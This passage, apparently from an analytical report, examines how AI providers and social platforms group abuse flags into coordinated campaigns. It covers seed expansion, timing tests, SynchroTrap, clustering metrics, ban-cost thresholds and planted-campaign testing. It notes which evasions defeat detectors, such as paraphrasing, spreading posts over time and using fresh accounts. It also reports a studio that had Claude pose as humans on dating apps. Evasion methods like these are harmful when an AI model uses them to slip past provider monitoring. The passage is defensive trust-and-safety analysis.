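An investigator who already knows some of the campaign's accounts can look for others that deviate in the same way, even if some unrelated group is more conspicuous. Khilar recovered nearly all of a campaign this way, starting from 30% of its accounts and adding the 50 accounts most similar to them. The method worked in populations of 2,500 to 10,000 accounts, where colluders made up 2% to 0.5% of the total. Searching without known accounts had failed at these shares.

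Even in this idealised test, where Khilar knew the campaign's size, adding 50 accounts brings in innocent ones. If 15 colluders are already known, only 35 remain to be found, so at least 15 of the 50 added accounts must be innocent. An investigator who didn't know the campaign's size would have to decide how many accounts to add, and could easily add too many or too few.

The monitor could supply some of the known accounts needed to start, because nearly all the accounts it flagged were colluders in the tests where it worked. But it flagged only those that contributed most to the group's common direction, about 6 to 15 accounts in a campaign of 50. That is usually less than the 30% that Khilar started with, and in a large population the monitor may not find even those, so accounts that share a payment card may be a better starting point.

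Investigators can use timing to find more of a campaign's accounts from a smaller set of known ones. In a later study, Khilar used three tests for whether another account belongs to the same pool: whether it is busy when the known accounts are idle, whether its requests start just after their answers end, and whether it is busy when they are. The method chooses a test for the search by hiding each known account in turn and checking which test ranks the hidden accounts highest, so the investigator needn't know in advance which one suits the campaign.

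The results depended on how the software chose accounts. With a fifth of a pool already known, Khilar ranked all other accounts, took as many from the top as the pool contained, and measured the share that belonged to the pool. The share was 72% when the software picked accounts at random and 29% when it always picked the least busy one. An earlier ranking had done no better than chance where AI agents used a fresh account for each task. The share was 100% for a legitimate company's pool.

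The company's perfect result shows why the starting accounts must be chosen carefully. Starting from known accounts avoids much of the base-rate problem, because the provider searches only after it has a good reason to suspect somebody, instead of testing every group on the service. But if that first suspicion is wrong, the search can spread the mistake to more accounts. For example, if a starting account belongs to a customer who was only benchmarking a model, expansion may collect the rest of that customer's accounts.

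A provider could try to confirm the result by slowing the suspected accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watching whether their work moves elsewhere. In Khilar's simulations, this test exposed every campaign that reassigned its work to accounts not yet flagged. The test also gave a positive result in 82% to 98% of runs for a harmless team of 20 accounts that shared a task queue. Like the timing evidence, it can show that accounts work together, but an investigator needs other evidence to learn what they are working on.

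### Coordinated accounts on social media

Social media companies have searched for coordinated accounts for more than a decade. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at about the same time. SynchroTrap, which Facebook ran on its own site and on Instagram, shows that the approach can work on a very large service.

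Two actions match if they involve the same object within a set period, such as an hour. Depending on the kind of abuse, the object may be a network address, a Facebook page or the Instagram user whom both accounts follow. The similarity of two accounts is the share of their actions that match:

similarity = matches / (actions of A + actions of B − matches)

If two accounts each follow ten people in a week and eight of those actions match, their similarity is 8 / (10 + 10 − 8), or about 0.67. SynchroTrap links every pair whose similarity is above a threshold, then groups all accounts that are connected directly or through other accounts. The same chaining rule can merge thousands of unrelated misuse flags, but false links should be rare here because two strangers seldom do most of the same things at the same hours for a week. Facebook also discarded groups of fewer than 200 accounts. Its security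 team had found that almost all members of larger groups were malicious.

In August 2013 SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts in total. Facebook's security specialists checked random samples of these accounts and confirmed that at least 99% were malicious in each of the five areas where the system ran. Three of those areas had an older method for comparison, which had missed about 87% of the accounts SynchroTrap found there. Nobody measured how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap itself missed.

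Cao and colleagues attribute the synchrony to attackers having a limited number of machines and addresses, and to their customers paying for a certain number of likes or followers by a deadline. Distillers also want many answers quickly, so large distillation campaigns might leave similar patterns. Classmates doing the same homework would behave alike for an evening but probably not all week, while a company's scripts might behave alike every day.

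An AI provider lacks some of Facebook's advantages. A fraudulent like has a visible target, and thousands of accounts have to share that target for the fraud to work. Requests to an AI model often have no shared target, and each account can ask something different. The minimum group size is also too high. The operator in Bangladesh with 29 accounts and Khilar's campaigns of 50 would have fallen far below it, but lowering it would let in many more groups that match by accident.

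Political activity on social media is closer to the harder cases for an AI provider, because legitimate groups also act together on purpose. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, compared ten state-backed Twitter campaigns with four legitimate communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, security researchers and randomly chosen users. They linked accounts that, for example, posted the same text, hashtag or web address within a minute of each other, then trained a classifier on the size and shape of the resulting networks.

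When the classifier had been trained on earlier activity from the same campaigns and communities, 98.5% of its weekly detections were right. This fell to 60% for new campaigns and communities, in a test with three legitimate communities for every campaign. In another version with nine legitimate communities for every campaign and fewer campaigns for training, 28% were right. A real platform has far more than nine legitimate communities for every campaign.

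Vargas and colleagues examined the ten days on which the classifier erred most often. On three of them, it had mistaken politicians' reactions to an event for a campaign. These events were the US president's State of the Union address, a declaration of national emergency and Remembrance Sunday in Britain. They found no particular event behind the errors on the other seven days. Campaigns also differed so much that learning to recognise one gave limited help in recognising another.

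Even identical text may have an innocent source. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) gives the example of share buttons on news sites, which produce the same message for everyone who clicks. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) describes good results in detecting coordination but limited results in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic. Khilar's monitor has the same difficulty telling distillers from companies that benchmark models.

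Quiet campaigns are harder to tell apart from ordinary users who behave alike. *TeleTwin* inserted campaigns written by a language model into real traffic from up to 195 Telegram channels. A detector that compared the meaning of posts ranked the campaign channels above real ones almost perfectly when each pushed its message four times a day. When ten channels each pushed a vague rumour once a day in their own style, the detector still ranked most of them above most real channels, with an AUC of 0.87. But on average only 3% of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign, and the rest were real channels that resembled one another.

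To catch 80% of that quiet campaign, the detector would have wrongly flagged 16.6% of the real channels. It flagged 29% of the channels that collect public intelligence reports and 30% of those offering alternative views of geopolitics, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. Some categories contained only a few channels, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Channels that repeat the same sources as their neighbours, as many news aggregators do, were most at risk of being wrongly flagged.

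## Judging a grouping and the cost of its errors

A grouping can be good enough for one decision and far too poor for another. For example, an analyst who wrongly suspects a news channel loses a few minutes, but a platform that closes the channel on the same evidence silences a real publisher. Premise 5 requires that a group support a better decision than its flags taken singly. Whether it does depends on how often the method groups flags wrongly and on what people do with the groups.

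### Scoring a grouping

Researchers who sort papers and patents by author have a similar problem, because many authors share a name. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024), which covers inventors' names on patents, defines two common families of measures. In a hypothetical example, ten flags come from three campaigns: five from A, three from B and two from C.

Pairwise measures look at every pair of flags:

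pairwise precision = pairs correctly grouped together / all pairs grouped together
pairwise recall = pairs correctly grouped together / all pairs from the same campaign

Campaign A contains 10 pairs, B contains 3 and C contains 1, 14 in total. Suppose a method merges A and B. The merged group of eight has 28 pairs and C has one, so the method groups 29 pairs together, and 14 of them are correct. Precision is 14/29, or 48%, and recall is 100%. If the method instead keeps A and B apart but splits A into groups of three and two, it groups 3 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 8 pairs, all correct. Precision is then 100% and recall is 8/14, or 57%.

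B-cubed measures take one flag at a time. For flag i, let P(i) be the group that the method put it in and T(i) its true campaign. With N flags,

B-cubed precision = (1/N) · Σ |P(i) ∩ T(i)| / |P(i)|
B-cubed recall = (1/N) · Σ |P(i) ∩ T(i)| / |T(i)|

After the merger, each of A's flags is in a group where 5 of the 8 flags come from its own campaign. For each of B's flags the share is 3 of 8, and C's two flags are in a perfect group. After the split, three of A's flags are together with 3 of the campaign's 5, and the other two with 2 of 5. This gives

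precision after the merger: (5 × 5/8 + 3 × 3/8 + 2 × 1) / 10 = 62.5%
recall after the split: (3 × 3/5 + 2 × 2/5 + 5 × 1) / 10 = 76%

B-cubed recall after the merger and B-cubed precision after the split are both 100%.

The pairwise scores are lower because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of a group's size. *A fast and integrative algorithm for clustering performance evaluation* (2021) gives the example of a group of 10, with 45 pairs, and a group of 1,000, with 499,500. In the merger, the group of eight contains 28 of the 29 pairs but only 8 of the 10 flags, so its errors count for more in the pairwise score.

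Large campaigns can also make a pairwise score misleadingly high. Suppose a provider has one campaign of 1,000 flags and 100 campaigns of 10 flags each. A method groups the large campaign perfectly but leaves every flag from the small ones on its own. Pairwise recall is 499,500 / 504,000, or 99%, although the method has missed 100 of the 101 campaigns. B-cubed recall is 55%. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* uses a version of B-cubed that gives each campaign equal weight, which puts recall at 11%. This last figure is the most useful one for a provider worried about small, careful operators.

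Neither family shows how many campaigns the method got exactly right. *A Practioner's Guide to Evaluating Entity Resolution Results* (2015) warns that pairwise scores can look too optimistic when the user cares only about the final entity. *Systematic Review and Quantitative Comparison of Cyberattack Scenario Detection and Projection* (2020) sets out measures from network defense that count whole attacks. Fragmentation is the number of groups that are only a piece of a larger attack, divided by the number of true attacks. Mis-association is the share of groups that are neither correct nor a piece of one attack. In the example, the merger gives a fragmentation of 0 and a mis-association of 1/2, while the split gives 2/3 and 0. An investigator can see from these two numbers which kind of mistake a method tends to make, but the review found that researchers hardly used them.

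A method's score also depends on how the provider counts flags that the method leaves ungrouped. *OC-AND* (2026), a benchmark for sorting papers by author, excludes a paper from the score if the system makes no prediction for it. If a provider did the same with flags, a method could raise its score by skipping the difficult ones. The provider can avoid this by counting each ungrouped flag as a group of one.

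### The decision that follows

The split in the example gets a higher F1 than the merger, both for pairs (73% to 65%) and for B-cubed (86% to 77%), but that ranking would be wrong for some decisions.

| Decision | Cost of a merge error | Cost of a split error |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting flags for review | An investigator reads unrelated flags together | Two investigators work on one operator |
| Asking for proof of identity | Innocent customers have to show documents | Some of the operator's accounts escape the check |
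| Banning the whole group | Innocent customers lose access | The operator keeps working accounts |
| Counting operators | The total is too low | The total is too high |

*A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation* (2026) puts precision first because merging two authors does more damage than splitting one. An AI provider has the same reason to put precision first when it bans groups, but not when it sorts flags for review. An investigator can quickly discard a few unrelated flags but may never see the ones the method left out.

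The scores also don't measure whether the merged parties are abusive. If A and B are both fraud rings, banning the merged group harms no innocent users, even though pairwise precision is only 48%. If B's three flags come from a security firm that tests its clients' networks, the same ban cuts off the firm. Before banning a group, the provider needs to know what share of the group's accounts belong to any abusive operator, as well as whether they belong to the same one.

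### When to ban a whole group

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, treats the general problem of deciding when errors have unequal costs. Let p be the probability that an account belongs to an abusive operator, B the cost of banning an innocent customer and L the cost of leaving an abusive account open. Banning has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Banning is cheaper when

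p > B / (B + L)

If a wrongful ban does nine times as much harm as a missed account, the provider should ban an account only when the probability p that it deserves a ban is above 90%. Adding up the expected harm across all the accounts in a group gives the same rule for banning the whole group, using the average p of its accounts.

A group's average p can hide weak links. Suppose B is 9, L is 1, and a group has 16 accounts with a p of 99% and four with a p of 60%. The average is 91%, so the whole group passes. Banning all 20 accounts has an expected cost of 15.8, leaving them all alone costs 18.2, and banning only the 16 strong cases costs 3.8. A provider should therefore apply the rule to each account, using the group as evidence about that account, unless there is a separate reason to act on all of them at once.

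One such reason is that L isn't simply a sum over accounts. An operator who loses 16 of 20 accounts may do the same work through the remaining four, in which case the partial ban achieves little. This favours removing all the accounts at once, or none until the investigation is complete.

The expected number of wrongful bans is a poor measure of the risk of banning a group, because the judgments about its accounts tend to be right or wrong together. If an investigator is 95% sure that sixty accounts belong to a known fraud ring, the expected number of innocent accounts is three. But if all sixty belong to one company, banning them has a 95% chance of harming nobody and a 5% chance of cutting off the entire company.

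Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic cut off Belo, a company with more than sixty accounts, in an email that did not explain which rule Belo had broken. Staff lost access to the model, their integrations and their conversation histories. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and the ban appears to have been a false positive. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic had linked Belo to somebody else's campaign. The sixty accounts did belong together, so the mistake was in the decision to cut them off rather than in the grouping.

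Search Engine Journal reported that a YouTube creator with 350,000 subscribers said an automated system had closed the channel after connecting it to an unrelated banned account. YouTube then reviewed hundreds of complaints about closed channels. According to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* (2025), YouTube upheld the vast majority of the closures, reversed a handful and found no bug. The result is reassuring, although YouTube was checking its own decisions.

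Appeals give some idea of how often an AI provider bans the wrong people. From January to June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or 11% of those appealed. In the previous six months, it reversed 1,700 of 52,000, or 3%. The rise could mean that more of the bans were mistaken or that reviewers became more willing to reverse them. The 42,000 reversals were only 0.4% of the 11.4 million bans in the later period, but most banned users never appealed. If 11% of all those bans were wrong, about 1.2 million users were wrongly banned. The true number is probably much lower, since people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. Anthropic does not publish how many of the reversed bans had relied on a link to another account.

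### Steps short of a ban

When Anthropic detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale of Claude, it can require users to prove their identity and ban those who fail. Suppose such a check has an expected cost of 0.5 for an innocent customer, mostly because a few customers can't or won't complete it. Suppose also that 30% of an operator's accounts get through. With the earlier costs, the three choices compare like this:

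do nothing: p
check identity: 0.5 × (1 − p) + 0.3 × p
ban: 9 × (1 − p)

The check has the lowest expected loss for any p between about 42% and 97%. The four doubtful accounts from the earlier group have a p of 60%, well inside that range. A provider with a small, reversible step available can therefore act on much weaker groupings than one that can only ban or do nothing.

The benefit of an identity check depends on how many operators pass it. The criminal who moved from hotel booking platforms to AI companies ran an account factory that got through automated identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces. The criminal also sent victims to lookalike verification sites, where they completed a genuine check and the criminal captured the verified session. If 80% of an operator's accounts passed, the check would be better than doing nothing only when p was above 71%.

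An identity check could also produce new evidence linking accounts, for instance if two accounts submit the same document. But Anthropic promises in *Identity verification on Claude* to use verification data only to confirm who the user is, which may rule out using it to link accounts. Providers can also make bans less harmful. Under Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, people banned from its individual plans for breaking the usage policy can still log in and export their data. That would help a wrongly banned user, but a company that relies on Claude for its daily work would still have to stop work.

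### Acting against an organisation

Anthropic prefers to attribute proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one by one. This makes sense if split errors are the main worry, as when Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after losing the first.

Waiting also does harm, because the accounts keep working while investigators look for the rest. An account that sends 1,000 distillation requests a day will send 14,000 more in two weeks. Anthropic limits this harm by blocking requests and banning accounts once it is confident that they belong to a distillation campaign or other unauthorised use, even if it doesn't know which organisation is behind them.

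Its case against a Chinese app studio shows how grouping can inform a decision to ban. The studio built more than 20 dating apps, charged users for messages and matches, and used Claude to play people on the apps while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.4 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the payments nor the deception was visible in any single exchange. A reviewer who read one conversation would have had little reason to ban anybody. Together with the studio's developer documents and its other accounts, the conversations were evidence of a large fraud.

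This strongly supports premise 5 in cases where flags are ambiguous individually but clear together. OpenAI similarly places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context, so it focuses on patterns of behaviour. Grouping adds much less when a single flag already justifies a ban, as when an account openly asks for ransomware. In those cases, it mainly helps to find the operator's other accounts.

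### Why the truth is hard to obtain

Every score above requires knowing the true campaigns, but a provider usually knows only what its own investigators concluded. This can make a method look better or worse than it is. Suppose an operator has 40 accounts, and investigators found 30 of them through a shared payment card. A method that also relies on cards finds the same 30, so its recall is 100% against the investigators' list, though its true recall is 75%. A better method finds those 30 and six of the other ten. Because those six aren't on the list, they are counted as mistakes, and the method's precision appears to be 83% when it is really 100%. *TeleTwin* similarly criticizes lists of accounts removed by social media platforms as incomplete and biased towards what the platforms already detect.

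Investigators may also be unsure of their own groups. OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts whose Korean-speaking users were developing malware. Each account seemed to have one job, such as converting browser extensions or configuring VPN servers, and many were active in the same narrow time windows. The activity overlapped with a published report on attacks against South Korean embassies and fitted what security researchers know about North Korean groups, but OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the activity to them. Grouping these accounts by subject would split them up, but nobody outside the operation knows for certain whether that would be an error.

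Published cases are not a representative sample, because Anthropic picks its most notable ones and OpenAI reported on only about 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. A method tuned on these cases would be fitted to the habits of operators who were big or unusual enough to write about.

Even a perfect record at one provider can cover only part of a campaign. The dating-app studio used Claude for the conversations, a small model from another company to suggest replies for its human workers and to rate faces, and an image editor to make profile pictures. The image company would have seen requests for portraits. Anthropic passed the relevant details to the other companies. One of Anthropic's published reports exposed an influence operation, and OpenAI learned from it that the operation was linked to the actor behind "A2Z", a campaign OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

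Suppose the ten flags from the earlier example all come from one campaign, with five at one provider, three at a second and two at a third. Each provider groups its own flags perfectly and scores 100% on its own records. Across the three providers, though, only 14 of the campaign's 45 pairs of flags are grouped together, so pairwise recall is 31%. No provider can raise that figure by improving its own method, because each missing pair is split between two providers.

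### Tests with known members

When researchers have no alerts whose true campaigns are known, they can simulate the campaigns themselves. Tijjani, Ghita and colleagues (2026), in *S-DAPT-2026*, simulated multi-stage attacks on a university network and produced fourteen types of alert from known campaigns. They did this because they knew of no public dataset that covers every stage of such an attack, and because more than 85% of intrusion detection research still relies on old datasets. The 2020 review found that most methods already scored too well on the popular datasets for common measures to distinguish them, and concluded that these measures could not show whether a method was useful in practice. Simulated alerts carry a different risk, because the people who write the simulator also decide which traits identify a campaign.

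*TeleTwin*, the October 2026 study of Telegram, allows a direct comparison between campaigns planted in real traffic and campaigns planted in a simulation. Each campaign had 5 to 20 invented channels that pushed fictional stories among ordinary posts. In real traffic, the simpler detectors failed as soon as the campaign used an easy countermeasure.

| What the detector compares | AUC under good conditions | AUC under harder conditions |
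|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36 to 0.53 (reworded posts) |
| Posting times | 0.95 to 0.97 (within five minutes) | 0.42 to 0.54 (spread over six hours) |
| Shared words and phrases | 0.86 to 0.93 (reworded, with distinctive names) | 0.74 to 0.80 (vague rumours without names) |
| Meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day) | 0.87 to 0.94 (one a day) |

Paraphrasing made the identical-text detector useless. Comparing meanings survived paraphrasing and even translation, as long as the channels pushed the story often.

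In the simulation, a language model played 100 channels, each based on the posting history of a real one, while the posts of 20 official and state media channels were replayed unchanged. The detector that compared meanings had found a paraphrased campaign perfectly in real traffic, but in two simulated runs its AUC was 0.61 and 0.58. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it flagged more than half of the 120 innocent ones. It did worse mainly because the simulated channels all wrote alike. Their typical similarity score was about 40 times that of the real channels, so the entire background looked like a coordinated campaign. The campaign's channels also published more ordinary posts in the simulation, which diluted the signal.

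Some simulated channels also repeated the campaign's stories in their own words, and the detector flagged many of these channels. They had no part in running the campaign, so including them in the group would be a merge error, even though the campaign had caused their posts.

A test inside a simulation can thus make a method look much worse than it is, and a simulation with an unrealistically varied background could make it look better than it is. Planting campaigns in real traffic avoids this problem. But *TeleTwin* evaluated each campaign separately, so it measured how well detectors distinguish a campaign from ordinary channels but not whether they would confuse two campaigns with each other.

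### A test of transfer

A provider could run the missing test on its own service. Testers would carry out campaigns through real accounts, using fictional targets and harmless content in place of working malware. The provider's usual monitors and grouping methods would keep running, and the investigators would not know which accounts belonged to the testers.

The test should independently vary the number of campaigns planted at the same time and how much they share. For example, it could plant 1, 10 or 100 campaigns of 20 accounts each. The campaigns would share nothing in one version, the same account seller and proxies in a second, and some of the accounts themselves in a third. If precision falls as the number of campaigns rises even when they share nothing, the method can't reliably separate many campaigns at once. If it falls only when they share infrastructure, the method relies too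 heavily on infrastructure to group accounts.

Planting campaigns also lets the provider measure errors that involve real customers. The provider knows every member of a planted campaign, so any real account grouped with it is a mistake. The method must group the full traffic, because false links per flag rise with the number of flags and a small sample would understate the rate.

Groups that contain only real accounts still have no known correct grouping to check against. To assess these groups, investigators could pick flags at random and try to reconstruct the whole campaign behind each one. *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms* (2022) shows how to estimate pairwise precision and recall from such samples if the relative chance of picking each campaign is known. A campaign with 1,000 flags is 100 times as likely to be picked as one with 10, so each result from the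 larger campaign should get a hundredth of the weight. The estimates would still depend on the investigators' judgement, but the cases would not be chosen for being notable.

The testers should learn which of their accounts the provider caught and adapt over several rounds, since a real operator would notice bans too. Some of their accounts should be months old, because real operators often use old ones and new ones may be easier to spot. The testers should also plant harmless groups, such as a company that spreads its work over several accounts and a class doing the same homework. *TeleTwin* recommends reporting false alarms separately for each community, and a provider could do this by country and type of customer.

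Premise 5 is about decisions, so grouping scores alone would not settle it. The provider could randomly assign investigators to see the same flags one account at a time, sorted by a simple rule such as a shared payment card, or grouped by the method under test. Each investigator would choose to ban, check or leave every account within a fixed number of hours. The provider would then add up the costs of the wrong choices, using values for B and L it had recorded before the test. If the investigators who saw the method's groups did no better than those using the simple rule, the method would have failed, even if its B-cubed score was high.
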